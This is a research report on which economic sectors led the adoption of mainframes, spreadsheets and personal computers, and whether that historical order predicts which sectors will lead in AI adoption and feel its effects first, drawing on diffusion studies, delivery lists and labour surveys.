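# Which sectors lead the adoption of general-purpose technologies, and what this predicts for AI

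## The question, and what counts as a sector leading

A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). A sector, such as construction or finance and insurance, is a group of businesses that official statistics class together by what they produce. New technologies rarely reach every sector at the same time. Economists have studied who adopts them first, and why, since at least 1957, when Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, counts it as the first empirical work on the subject by an economist.

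The adoption order of a technology is the ranking of sectors by how early or how heavily they use it. Some industries adopted mainframe computers, spreadsheets and enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems years before others. (ERP is software that runs a firm's finance, purchasing, production, sales and personnel from one shared database.) This report tests the claim that sectors that were early with past business technologies will also be early with AI, and that AI's effects will follow in the same order. For example, if banks bought computers long before construction firms did, then banks should also be ahead with AI, and the first productivity gains, job losses and serious accidents from AI should appear in banks.

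The claim can fail if the order in which sectors adopt changes from one technology to the next. It can also fail if the order holds but the effects arrive on a different schedule. Early adopters often pay for a long time before they gain anything, so an early sector can look worse off for years than one that has not started. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, cite research showing that American hospitals without a large local pool of health-IT workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after installing electronic medical records.

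### Three features, and some awkward cases

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology is widely used, can keep improving technically, and enables innovation in the sectors that apply it.

Electricity illustrates wide use. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that all 15 branches of American manufacturing they tracked adopted it at about the same time. Computing illustrates improvement, since they estimate that its price has fallen at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity did. The steam engine illustrates innovation in other sectors, because it gave shipping a new source of power and so a new kind of ship.

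Jovanovic and Rousseau add that most technologies have all three features to some degree, so the label marks a difference of degree, which matters for the choice of historical cases. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) treats the mainframe and the personal computer as two separate general-purpose technologies, and classes software like that of SAP, a large ERP vendor, as an application built on one. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet is an application of the personal computer. Mainframes are therefore the closest precedent for AI, and spreadsheets and ERP are less direct ones.

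AI's status is also unsettled. Agrawal and colleagues say it could be a new general-purpose technology, a further stage of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, a part of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all. If AI is a further stage of computing, we would expect the sectors that led in computing to lead again, and we would learn little from their lead about general-purpose technologies as a class. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and labour demand, cannot separate AI adoption from general digital adoption in its sector-level data.

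### How adoption spreads over time

The share of users usually follows an S-shaped diffusion curve over time. Adoption is slow at first, then fast, then levels off. Hall gives the example of electric motors, which supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898. Their share climbed steadily until about 1940 and settled near 90%, presumably because other engines suited a few specialised uses better.

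Hall describes two explanations for the shape, with different implications for sector rankings. In one, users differ in how much they stand to gain, so as the price falls, those with the most to gain buy first, then the large middle group, then the stragglers. A sector's rank would then reflect the nature of its work, which changes slowly. In the other, users might all gain equally but hear about the technology at different times, from neighbours who already have it. Rank would then depend on who knows whom, and a technology that everybody hears about in the same month could change the order.

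Hall also stresses that a firm always chooses between adopting now and deciding later, rather than between adopting and not adopting. The cost of learning a new system comes at the start and the firm cannot recover it, so waiting is valuable when the benefits are uncertain. A sector that adopts late may therefore have had good reasons to wait.

The curve also affects when a ranking is useful. If two sectors follow identical curves five years apart, the gap between them is a point or two in the early years, may reach thirty points in the steep middle, and shrinks again near the top. Rankings taken near either end of the curve are therefore mostly noise. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the gaps between manufacturing branches in their use of electricity were widest around 1919, well into the rise in adoption. They date the start of an era to the year when the technology reaches 1% use in the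 median sector, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Mainframes had been in commercial use for two decades by 1971, so starting there would miss the sectors that first led in using them.

### Co-invention

Suppose a plumbing-supply wholesaler with forty employees buys a computer in 1965 to print its invoices. For months nothing improves. The clerks keep customer accounts on cards, using their own abbreviations, and only the head clerk knows the discounts for old customers. So the firm has to number every customer and part and write down the discount rules, which starts an argument about what they are. It hires a programmer, trains the clerks to enter orders in a fixed form, and decides who corrects mistakes now that no one person sees a bill from start to finish. Because a wrong bill can lose a customer, the firm uses both the cards and the computer through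 the winter. In the spring, invoices start going out the day after delivery instead of at the end of the month. The owner also discovers that the computer can list everyone who pays late, which was not a reason for buying it.

All the work between the purchase and that spring is co-invention, meaning the changes users must make for themselves, such as new software, procedures and skills, before they benefit from a technology. Bresnahan and Greenstein, who introduced the term in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), argue that co-invention is often the bottleneck in technical progress. They note that hardware historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical central computing department's budget. Hall cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that a networked computer system costs about ten times as much in total as its hardware.

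### Reasons to expect the same order

Some sectors should find co-invention cheaper, or more rewarding, with almost any technology that handles information. An insurer's product is more or less a set of records, so a better way to process records affects most of what it does, whereas a roofing firm would benefit mainly in its office work. Firms with skilled staff can redesign procedures without outside help. Large firms can spread the cost of a redesign over more output, which matters because, as Hall notes, most adoption costs are fixed. Firms whose records are already complete and machine-readable can skip much of the work of preparing their data. Agrawal and colleagues cite Bresnahan's argument that Google, Facebook and Amazon profited early from AI because they had the data tools in place and could adapt their workflows quickly.

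Recent firm-level evidence on AI fits this picture. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked OpenAI's records for ChatGPT Enterprise, its paid workplace product, to the financial accounts of American public companies. Adopters were larger and more valuable than other companies, and spent more heavily on research and overheads. The comparison group may include firms that use a rival's AI, which would probably make the gap between adopters and non-adopters look smaller than it is.

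Adopting one technology can also prepare a firm for the next. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, asked whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later took up generative AI more readily. Modern firms are probably quicker to adopt both, so a plain comparison would mislead. Schubert therefore compared firms under different levels of pressure to offer remote work, based on whether rival employers in their labour markets were likely to offer it. A rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's share of remote job postings in 2021–22 raised the share of its postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. The effect was 0.7 points when comparing occupations within the same firm. It probably came through reusable digital systems and technical and managerial hires. Job postings reflect official hiring, so they miss employees who use chatbots unofficially.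 The estimates also control for sector, so they mostly compare firms within the same sector. They support the idea that readiness carries over from one technology to the next, but do not show that whole sectors keep the same rank in adoption.

Jovanovic and Rousseau computed rank correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1, for whole sectors. They found that the early leaders in electricity were still near the front decades later, but this shows stability only within one technology.

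### Reasons to expect a new order

Agrawal and colleagues accept this account of costs but object that it leaves out the benefits of adoption. The costs of co-invention are similar from one technology to the next, but the benefits differ. Steam supplied power, the internet made communication cheap, and AI, in their account, makes prediction cheap, so who gains most depends on what the technology does.

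Their best evidence is a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000 by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein. Establishments in big cities were more likely to have advanced internet systems such as ERP, as the co-invention argument predicts, since expertise is easier to find there. Basic tools such as email and web browsing were somewhat more common in small towns and rural areas, where cheap communication with distant firms was worth more. So the order of adoption depended on the application, even for one technology in one year. The same could well happen with AI, with chatbots spreading in one order and AI built into a company's own systems spreading in another. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, attributes AI's fast spread partly to its running on existing digital infrastructure and needing no specialised training. That is a good reason to doubt that chatbots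 will follow the old order, but a much weaker one for anything that requires the wholesaler's kind of redesign.

Past success can even be a handicap. Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 computing sites that had mainframes in 1989 through the move to client/server computing, in which networked desktop machines share the work with central servers. Scientific users, whose computing had few ties to office procedures, moved first. Organisationally complex sites moved last, although many technologists had expected them to lead because they were the most frustrated with their mainframes. At complex sites, a 25-point rise in the share of software written in-house lengthened the expected wait before starting by 10 to 15%. It did not delay the removal of the last mainframe, so this handicap was temporary. The study compares individual sites that were all heavy computer users already, so it is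 not enough to conclude that banks lost their lead to builders.

AI may also run into obstacles that earlier technologies did not. Agrawal and colleagues give an example, with illustrative numbers, of software that predicts heart attacks in an emergency department. For a patient with a 15% chance of a heart attack, doctors and administrators both prefer to start with a cheap stress test. If better software identifies patients with a 50% chance, the doctors still want the stress test, but the administrators now prefer to go straight to catheterisation, which is invasive but definitive. Because the software creates this disagreement, the hospital may decide not to use it. If this is right, AI should come late to places where several people with different incentives share a decision, even if those places adopted computers early.

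### Four ways to lead

Any test of which sectors lead needs a definition of "leading." A sector can lead in breadth, the share of its firms or workers using a technology at all, or in depth, how much of their work depends on it. The two can differ widely. On their broader definition, Bresnahan and Greenstein found that 7,515 of their 12,545 sites had started moving to client/server computing by the end of 1994, but only 1,857 had finished by retiring their last mainframe.

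The invented figures below describe three sectors and one technology in the same year.

| Invented sector | Firms using it | Workers employed at those firms | Its share of the sector's capital | Working hours that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law offices | 60% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Banks | 30% | 85% | 10% | 30% |
| Parcel carriers | 20% | 50% | 3% | 40% |

Law offices lead on share of firms. They also lead on share of capital, but mainly because they own little other equipment, so a few computers make up much of the total. Banks lead on share of workers because the few banks that use the technology are very large. Parcel carriers come last on these three measures, since most are tiny and their capital is in trucks and depots, but they rank first on depth because the big carriers cannot move parcels without the technology.

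Studies measure adoption in different ways. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured electricity by its share of horsepower and computers by their share of the capital stock. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) grades depth of adoption on five levels, from no mention of AI through exploration, pilot and use in production to deep integration, so a firm that uses AI without mentioning it gets the lowest grade. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau's AI adoption rate for late 2025 and January 2026 was 18% when every firm counted equally and 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The same study found that most firms using AI confined it to three or fewer tasks, and that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it. A survey of workers and a survey of firms can therefore rank sectors differently and both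 be correct.

The wording of a survey question can change a sector's measured AI adoption. In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A factory that used AI only to draft advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

A forecaster therefore starts by fixing the measure of adoption, before seeing how sectors rank on it. They then reconstruct the order in which sectors adopted mainframes, spreadsheets and ERP, using sources from the time and, where the records allow, the same sector boundaries throughout. Next, they test whether each order predicts the next, and whether it does so better than a simple guess such as "information-heavy sectors first". They then measure the current order for AI, write down a ranking with a date and a named data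 source that will settle it, and score the ranking once the data arrive. Productivity, jobs and safety come last, because each needs its own dates and measure before anyone can compare its order with the order of adoption.

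## Reconstructing the order for mainframe computers, 1950s to 1970s

Nobody seems to have surveyed computer use among American firms sector by sector in the 1950s. The share of firms using a computer, the most natural measure of breadth, is therefore missing for the years when the order took shape. The surviving sources are makers' delivery lists, company archives, one careful survey of a single industry, and a count of machines by sector for 1970. These allow two cruder measures, the date by which several organisations in a sector had computers at work and the number of machines per employee in 1970. Where the two agree, a sector's place in the order is fairly certain.

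In these records, "mainframe" covers machines from the million-dollar Univac down to the IBM 650, which a mid-sized firm could rent for a few thousand dollars a month. An organisation ran one or a few of them centrally, long before client/server systems spread the work across many computers.

### Reading a delivery list

The order of adoption can be reconstructed for the Univac, the first large computer to do extensive business work, because a typed list of the machines completed by February 1956 survives in its maker's papers. In *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, the business historian Yates (1993) used the list to trace the buyers. The first eight Univacs, delivered from 1951 to 1953, went to government agencies such as the Census Bureau, to universities and to the maker's own demonstration centre. In 1954 the maker, Remington Rand, shipped eight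 more. Government agencies, life insurers and U.S. Steel took two each, while General Electric and DuPont took one each. Two more life insurers received machines in 1955, again a quarter of the year's deliveries.

Government and universities came first, followed by heavy industry and life insurance together. No bank, retailer, railroad or builder received any of the first sixteen machines. But with only eight deliveries a year, one sale changes a sector's annual share by more than twelve percentage points, and the machines were so expensive that the list can rank only very large organizations.

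IBM's delivery list for its 701, a machine for scientific and engineering work, shows a different order of adoption for almost the same years. Eight of the nineteen 701s went to aircraft companies, among them Boeing, Lockheed and Douglas. Most of the others went to weapons laboratories, the Navy and other federal bodies, and none went to an insurer.

Government is near the front of both lists. *Analysis and Trends* (1961), part of a computer survey by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), explains that the Department of Defense paid for early development because the country could not wait for commercial demand to produce the machines. BRL itself had ENIAC, an electronic computer for ballistic tables, running in January 1947. The military led because it could pay for machines that nobody yet sold, so its lead is a poor guide to where the technology would fit best, and the same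 pattern need not hold for military uses of AI.

### Calculation and record-keeping

The two lists differ because organisations bought computers for two kinds of work. Scientific problems usually need a lot of arithmetic on a little data, whereas business jobs need a little arithmetic on a lot of data. In *Administrative Aspects of the Digital Computer*, a master's thesis from Boston University, Duggan (1960) explains that engineers could put up with slow input and output if the processor was fast, but offices needed fast card readers, tapes and printers, which the early machines lacked. Duggan says that from 1945 to 1955 computers did much mathematical work and little business work.

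A forecaster who dates adoption by the first scientific use will therefore put aircraft makers far ahead of insurers, but dating it by the first office use puts insurers ahead, even though many aircraft makers already owned a computer.

Engineering also led some firms to use computers they didn't own, so counts of machines miss them. In 1954 the Power Piping Division of Blaw-Knox, in Pittsburgh, was spending hundreds of engineering hours on each calculation of how a heated pipe strains against its anchors. It hired consultants, who worked with one of its own engineers to write a Univac program that solved a typical case in half an hour. The company didn't have enough of this work to justify owning a computer, so it bought time at a service centre in New York. The construction industry barely appears in the later counts, but by 1961, according to BRL, it was using computers to design structures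 and lay out roads.

By the late 1960s, even manufacturers used computers mainly for office work. In the MIT thesis *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) used data on nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms to sort 119 industries by what the machines did. Business data processing was the main use in 93 of them. Analysis made up at least a quarter of the applications in 13 industries, and the control of production processes did in another 13.

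### Why life insurers bought early

Life insurance is the best-documented case. Yates (1993), in *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*, describes information technology as the industry's production technology, because insurers produce only information and documents. A life policy may run for 50 years, during which the company must bill for premiums, record payments, calculate dividends, pay the agent and report to state regulators. This work is largely copying the same facts from one file to another.

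Life insurers were looking for machines long before there were computers. In 1890 twenty-five actuaries watched Herman Hollerith demonstrate his punched-card tabulator, which counted people for that year's census by reading holes in cards. The Prudential, which already had more than a million policies, installed the system within a year but found that it sorted cards too slowly. Its actuary, John Gore, invented a faster sorter, his brother-in-law built it, and the company was using it by 1895. Hollerith brought out a rival sorter in 1901 and soon improved on Gore's, but the Prudential kept its own incompatible system for about three decades. By one executive's account, Metropolitan Life also spent $1.25 million on an inventor's custom machines, and IBM ended up with the patents.

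Pressure on insurance offices grew after the Second World War, as the number of policies in force rose by more than 24% between 1948 and 1953 and companies had been short of junior clerks since 1940. Insurers also had staff who understood the new computing machines. Edmund Berkeley of the Prudential had helped build an early calculator for the Navy at Harvard during the war. In the last five months of 1946 he made 60 visits to discuss what such machines could do for insurers, and that December he ran a policy calculation on a Bell Laboratories machine. In 1947 he persuaded the Prudential to help fund the development of what became the Univac, partly to make the company less dependent on IBM.

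The Prudential signed a contract in 1948 to buy a computer for $150,000, with delivery due in June 1950, but the machine was late. Remington Rand bought the struggling developer in 1950, saw that the price was far too low, and got out of the contract in 1951 by threatening a long lawsuit. As a result, the insurer that had done most to bring the computer into existence was not among the first to install one. Installation dates can therefore reflect the supplier's troubles as much as the buyer's readiness.

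Meanwhile, the Society of Actuaries set up a committee in 1948 to find out what computers could do for life insurers. It began with mortality studies, which interested actuaries most, but found that they would not keep a machine busy. The committee then considered keeping every policy on magnetic tape. But looking up a single policy would have required reading through the tape in sequence, and nobody knew whether courts and state regulators would accept a record they could not see. In 1952 the committee settled on premium billing, with a plan that merged ten sets of cards and files into three. Much of the saving came from merging the files, not from using a computer. This is co-invention in the sense of the previous section, and the actuaries had worked out most of it on paper before any insurer owned a computer.

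### Copying the old procedures

Metropolitan Life had contributed two of the committee's four members and much of the plan. Yet when its first Univac arrived in the spring of 1954, the company ignored the plan and gave the machine the actuarial statistics that the committee had rejected. John Finelli, one of those two members, later explained that the Univac was untried in commercial work and that policyholders would not notice if the statistics were late. He also said that competing with the efficient punched-card operation would test the machine severely, and that the company wanted to learn the risks of keeping records on tape before it committed anything important. The punched-card equipment for the job rented for $225,000 a year, and Finelli estimated that savings on equipment and clerks would pay for the computer in four years, though the company laid nobody off.

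Franklin Life, which received its Univac that December, had about 1% as many policies. No single job would fill the machine, so the company had to redesign its processes. It merged twelve files into two and kept them on tape, without the backup punched cards that most insurers still kept. Yates suggests that size discouraged the largest insurers from changing much, because speeding up one existing job was enough to pay for their computer, and their files were too big for the machines of the day to handle all at once.

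Most insurers chose an easier way to adopt computers. At the end of 1954, IBM began delivering the 650, a smaller computer that read and punched cards and fitted into an existing punched-card office. An insurance accounting conference in 1956 had two papers on Univac applications and seventeen on the 650. Equitable Life of Iowa compared no other makes because its policy was to buy each kind of machine from one supplier. Even in 1964, the most common computer job in life insurance was premium billing, which the leading companies had begun to put on punched cards before computers came.

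### What the office computers did

Outside insurance, the most prominent installation was General Electric's Univac at Appliance Park in Louisville, Kentucky, the first American computer that a company installed mainly for administration. General Electric used it first for payroll, then for cost records and inventory, and then for sales records and billing. In a 1954 *Harvard Business Review* article, the company claimed that the machine could pay for itself by handling the pay of 5,000 employees in two hours a day.

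By February 1955 IBM had orders for 99 large office computers, but almost none of them were doing useful work. That year Peter Laubach, of a Harvard Business School group studying the subject, estimated that at most a dozen computers in the country were working on business administration and that two or three were in full operation. Companies placed orders partly because an order secured a place in the queue and in IBM's programming courses, and could be cancelled later. The sequence in which firms signed up therefore reflects fear of missing out as well as expected gain.

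A 1957 survey by the National Office Management Association found that half of the companies with more than 5,000 office workers had at least one large computer, such as IBM's 700 series. More of the installed computers were used for engineering calculations (56%) than for payroll or inventory control (38% each). Across firms of all sizes, only 0.4% had a large computer, while a third used punched-card machines, mainly for sales statistics, payroll and inventory, which were also the main office uses of computers.

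Data processing was often no cheaper by computer for early adopters. Companies sometimes underestimated by a factor of ten how long a program would take to run, and they budgeted for programming as a one-time expense when it turned out to be permanent and growing. Many had expected to eliminate most of the clerical jobs in an automated area, but later studies put the potential reduction at between nothing and a quarter. Companies that waited until about 1960 do not seem to have suffered for it. This weakens the idea that leading sectors gain most, though we can infer little from it about what happened after 1960, when machines were much better.

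### A survey of insurance offices

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry* (1966) provides something close to a diffusion curve for one sector. In the spring of 1963 the Bureau wrote to every American insurance carrier that had an establishment with 250 or more employees, and to 150 smaller carriers. These 410 companies employed 89% of the industry's workers. Late that year the Bureau sent a longer questionnaire to the 305 that had a computer, had one on order or rented time on one. Researchers also interviewed executives at 13 companies.

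Among the companies that returned the longer form, two had a computer at the end of 1954 and 17 had one a year later. There were 57 at the end of 1957, 126 in 1960 and 226 in 1963. Over the same period, the number of computers they had rose from 2 to 673. The first 17 companies had an average of nearly 10,000 office workers.

The sector's level of adoption in the earlier questionnaire depends heavily on the measure. In March 1963, 253 of the 410 companies (62%) had computers in place, but those companies employed 94% of the office staff. Use within companies was still well short of complete, since the typical company with a computer used it for nine of the 22 office jobs on the Bureau's list.

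The Bureau also tried to measure the effect on jobs. After companies completed the conversion, their office staff grew by 2.4% a year, down from 4.2%. Companies with newer computers kept growing at a steady rate, but they are a weak comparison group, though the closest the survey has to one. Most of the industry's employment growth over the decade came in its first five years, so some of the slowdown would probably have happened anyway.

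The yearly counts rely on what companies reported in 1963, so they omit any insurer that bought a computer in 1956, for example, but merged or failed before 1963. Because the early adopters were so large, these omissions probably have little effect on the overall pattern, and few industries have left records as good.

### Counting machines in 1970

The only count across the whole economy comes from the end of the period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974) divides 33,985 computers among sectors, using a file from the market-research firm International Data Corporation. Dividing these counts, and the Bureau's figures for computer staff, by approximate official employment in 1970 gives a rough measure of how intensively each sector used computers.

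| Sector | Computers, 1970 | Computers per 10,000 workers | Computer staff per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 5,073 | 13.9 | 295 |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 616 | 9.9 | 103 |
| Services | 7,448 | 6.4 | 163 |
| Manufacturing | 11,662 | 6.0 | 127 |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 2,090 | 4.6 | 114 |
| Government | 4,401 | 3.5 | 50 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 2,388 | 1.6 | 63 |
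| Construction | 236 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | 66 | 0.2 | 2 |

Manufacturing had a third of the machines, mainly because it was so large. Relative to employment, finance led on both measures, while construction and farming came last. Mining, a small sector, ranked second by machines and fifth by staff. This is a guess, but the gap may exist because oil companies could run scientific computers with few clerks to prepare their data.

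The services and government rows are the least reliable. Services include bureaus that sold computer time to firms in other sectors. Official employment figures count teachers at public schools and universities as government workers, while the computer file may have put the machines they used under services. If so, government's intensity could be two or three times what the table shows.

The file counts a small card machine the same as the largest system on the market. It must also have left out a great many computers, probably small ones, because the Bureau puts the number in the country at more than 100,000 by the early 1970s. Trade and construction may have had more than their share of the missing machines, but the omissions would have to be very uneven to close the twentyfold gap between construction and finance.

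### Sectors without a count

Banks had as much paper as insurers, but much of it was cheques, which arrived from outside in every format. Before a computer could read them, the banks had to agree on a standard line of characters in magnetic ink. Bank of America demonstrated a cheque-processing computer in 1955 and began using production machines in 1959. By 1974, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, most banks and utilities used magnetic-ink or optical readers. The 1970 count groups banks with insurers and property firms, so it does not show when banks in particular adopted computers.

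Utilities and railroads are harder still to place. Both were large users of punched cards, and Hollerith's first commercial customer, in the 1890s, was the New York Central Railroad. A utility's monthly bills also resemble an insurer's premium notices. These facts make early adoption plausible, but they don't establish when either sector installed computers.

Retail as a whole adopted computers late, but one company with a problem suited to them was years ahead of the sector. John Plain, a Chicago mail-order house, sold about 8,000 gift and household items through about a thousand mostly rural shops, and needed to know each day what was still in stock. In 1953, before any insurer had a Univac, it replaced sixty clerks with ten operators and a custom-built computer that could handle 90,000 transactions a day.

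Small firms adopted computers late almost everywhere. Many could not afford a machine or did not have enough work to fill its time, so they rented hours from computer makers, universities, consultants, punched-card bureaus or other companies. The 1963 insurance survey found 27 companies that relied entirely on rented time and 75 with no computer plans. Together these companies had about 3% of the office jobs. Counts of installations leave out small firms that only rented time, so they probably make small businesses look like later adopters than they were.

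### How far to trust the record

Several sources on early computers do not break them down by sector. BRL's survey describes 222 computer systems one by one and lists the industries that used them only in passing. *Computers and Automation*, a magazine Berkeley founded, published regular counts by maker and model. Its *Digital Computer Census* (1962) gives more than 14,000 installations at the end of 1961, but about half were card calculators and other lesser machines. Model names help a little in separating scientific from office work. IBM had delivered 90 of its 704, designed for scientists, and 165 of its 705, which it sold to offices.

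The broadest account is *The Digital Hand*, a three-volume history (2004 to 2008) by James Cortada, a historian who also worked for IBM. The first volume covers manufacturing, transport and retailing, the second finance, telecommunications and media, and the third government and education. Industry histories like this explain well what a sector did with computers and when its leaders began, but they are less useful for ranking sectors, because each draws on that industry's own trade press and surveys, which did not cover the same questions in the same years.

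Archives also over-represent firms that lasted and suppliers that succeeded. Metropolitan Life kept its papers, but few builders that rented a computer in 1965 did. IBM's records are much fuller than those of its smaller competitors, and its customers were disproportionately firms that already rented its punched-card equipment. Both biases make insurers look early and builders late. The 1970 count does not depend on company archives and shows the same general order, so the biases probably exaggerate the order rather than create it.

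The table below groups the sectors into bands because the evidence does not support an exact ranking. Confidence is high where dated installations or a survey agree with the 1970 count, medium where only one kind of evidence is good, and low where the placement relies on scattered examples or inference. The table places each sector by its earliest substantial use of computers, whether for calculation or office work.

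| Band | Sector | Main evidence | Main route in | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 1953 | Military and other federal agencies | ENIAC; first Univacs; 701 deliveries | Calculation, then records | High |
| 1. By 1953 | Aircraft makers | Eight of nineteen 701s | Calculation | Medium |
| 1. By 1953 | Universities | First Univacs | Calculation | Medium |
| 2. 1954 to 1957 | Large insurers, life insurers first | Delivery list; 1963 survey; 1970 count | Records | High |
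| 2. 1954 to 1957 | Large manufacturers of steel, chemicals and electrical goods | 1954 Univac deliveries; 1970 count | Both | High for giants, low for the rest |
| 2. 1954 to 1957 | Oil companies | In use by 1961; mining's place in the 1970 count | Calculation | Low on the date |
| 3. Late 1950s to mid-1960s | Banks | Cheque processing from 1959 | Records | Medium |
| 3. Late 1950s to mid-1960s | Utilities, telephone companies and railroads | Punched-card history; 1970 count | Records | Low |
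| 4. Mostly 1960s | Wholesale and retail trade | 1970 count, with John Plain as an exception | Records | Medium |
| 4. Mostly 1960s | Hospitals, schools and local government | 1970 count, with unclear boundaries | Records | Low |
| 5. Few machines by 1970 | Construction and farming | 1970 count | Calculation in construction | Medium |
| 5. Few machines by 1970 | Small firms in most sectors | 1957 and 1963 surveys | Rented time | High for ownership, low for use |

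## Reconstructing the order for spreadsheets and personal computers, 1979 to 2003

The best source on computer adoption after 1979 is a household survey that asked people about their own work. Delivery lists and counts of machines are a poor guide to these years because a single accountant could decide to get a personal computer, whereas a company that wanted a mainframe had to sign a contract and find a room for it, which left records. The survey puts the sectors in a familiar order, with finance at the top and construction and farming at the bottom, but a worker's occupation predicted computer use much better than their sector did.

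### What a spreadsheet let one person do

VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote for the Apple II, was the first spreadsheet program to sell widely. Each cell in its on-screen grid could hold a label, a number or a formula that referred to other cells. Suppose the manager of a furniture factory has planned next year's budget on paper, with a column for each month and a row for each cost. If the price of timber rises, she has to rework every total that depends on it, perhaps eighty of them, and will probably get one wrong. In VisiCalc she changes one cell and the program recalculates the rest. She can also quickly test other timber prices, which hardly anyone would bother to do on paper.

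Accountants and analysts already worked in rows and columns, so they had little to learn to use a spreadsheet. Co-invention had taken the mainframe's first buyers years, but with spreadsheets it mostly meant one person copying a paper form onto a screen, and the same person got the benefit.

Personal Software shipped the first copy of VisiCalc on 17 October 1979. *VisiCalc 1979*, an account from the publisher's side, gives sales of 1,293 copies by the end of that month and about 7,600 by the end of the following March. EBSCO puts the total at about a million over six years. By then a lawsuit between the program's makers and its publisher had used up the money for improvements, and Lotus 1-2-3 had overtaken it. Lotus 1-2-3 went on sale on 26 January 1983 and combined a spreadsheet with graphics and a database. History of Information's *Mitchell Kapor Produces Lotus 1-2-3, the first "Killer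 App" for the PC* gives its first-year sales as $54 million. Tweney points out in *Jan. 26, 1983* that it helped to sell the IBM PC and its imitators, much as VisiCalc had helped to sell the Apple II.

### A purchase small enough to make alone

An analyst who wanted a calculation done by mainframe had to ask the computer department, which had payroll and billing to run first and might not have a programmer free for weeks. An Apple II with a disk drive and a copy of VisiCalc cost a few thousand dollars, about the same as a month's rent on an IBM 650 in the 1950s, and many department heads could approve the purchase themselves. Shops sold the machine over the counter, and the buyer didn't need to write a program in the usual sense.

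The evidence that people bypassed the computer department is weaker than the story's popularity suggests. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software*, many customers bought an Apple specifically to run VisiCalc. In a panel transcript from the Computer History Museum (2013), the program's makers and publisher discuss the difficulties of selling through retailers, which at least confirms that it was sold that way. But sales figures do not distinguish analysts acting alone from small businesses or hobbyists.

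### Asking workers

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey from which the US government estimates unemployment, included questions about computers in October 1984 and again in 1989, 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2003. According to the Census Bureau, the basic questions stayed much the same over the first four rounds. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) uses the survey to estimate that 25% of workers used a computer on the job in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 47% in 1993. Growth then slowed, and the share reached 55.5% in 2003.

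In 1984 interviewers asked whether a person "directly used a computer at work." The Census Bureau chose this wording to leave out people, such as managers, who only received computer printouts (Kominski 1988, *Computer Use in the United States*). The figures cover both personal computers and terminals connected to mainframes, because the question did not distinguish between them.

The table below combines Kominski's figures with 1993 figures from Kusmin's *Computer Use by Rural Workers is Rapidly Increasing* and 2003 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005). The last column is the Bureau's 2003 figure for the share of workers who used a computer, multiplied by its figure for the share of those users who worked with spreadsheets or databases.

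| Sector | Used a computer at work, 1984 | 1993 | 2003 | Used spreadsheets or databases, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 55.5% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 59% |
| Government | 38.0% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 44% |
| Manufacturing | 26.2% | 44.3% | 51.9% | 37% |
| Mining | 29.5% | not listed | 42.5% | 33% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 18.0% | 52.2% wholesale, 33.3% retail | 51.1% | 30% |
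| Transport and utilities | 29.3% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 29% |
| Construction | 6.8% | 16.7% | 28.1% | 19% |
| Farming | 4.2% | not listed | 20.2% | 12% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The government row covers only public administration in the first two years but adds public schools and universities in 2003, and the 2003 figures for the other sectors leave out the self-employed. Small differences between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, but the gap between finance and construction, which was 49 points in 1984, 63 in 1993 and 54 in 2003, is far too large for these changes to explain. Two diffusion curves some years apart would produce roughly this pattern of a gap that widens and then narrows.

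Finance's lead in 1984 probably owed more to mainframes than to spreadsheets. In finance, 60% of women used a computer, compared with 44% of men, and Kominski mentions that the sector's workers included bank tellers and data keyers. Many of them were probably using successors to the machines that banks and insurers had installed twenty years earlier. By 2003 computers had spread widely through sectors that once had few of them. Among computer users, 67% of those in construction worked with spreadsheets or databases, compared with 72% in finance. Most of the gap between the two sectors in spreadsheet and database use therefore came from how many people used a computer at all.

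### Occupation against sector

In 1984, computers were useful to construction cost estimators but to few bricklayers. Autor and colleagues found that 40% of white-collar workers used a computer that year, compared with 7% of blue-collar workers. By 1993, the figures were 68% and 17%.

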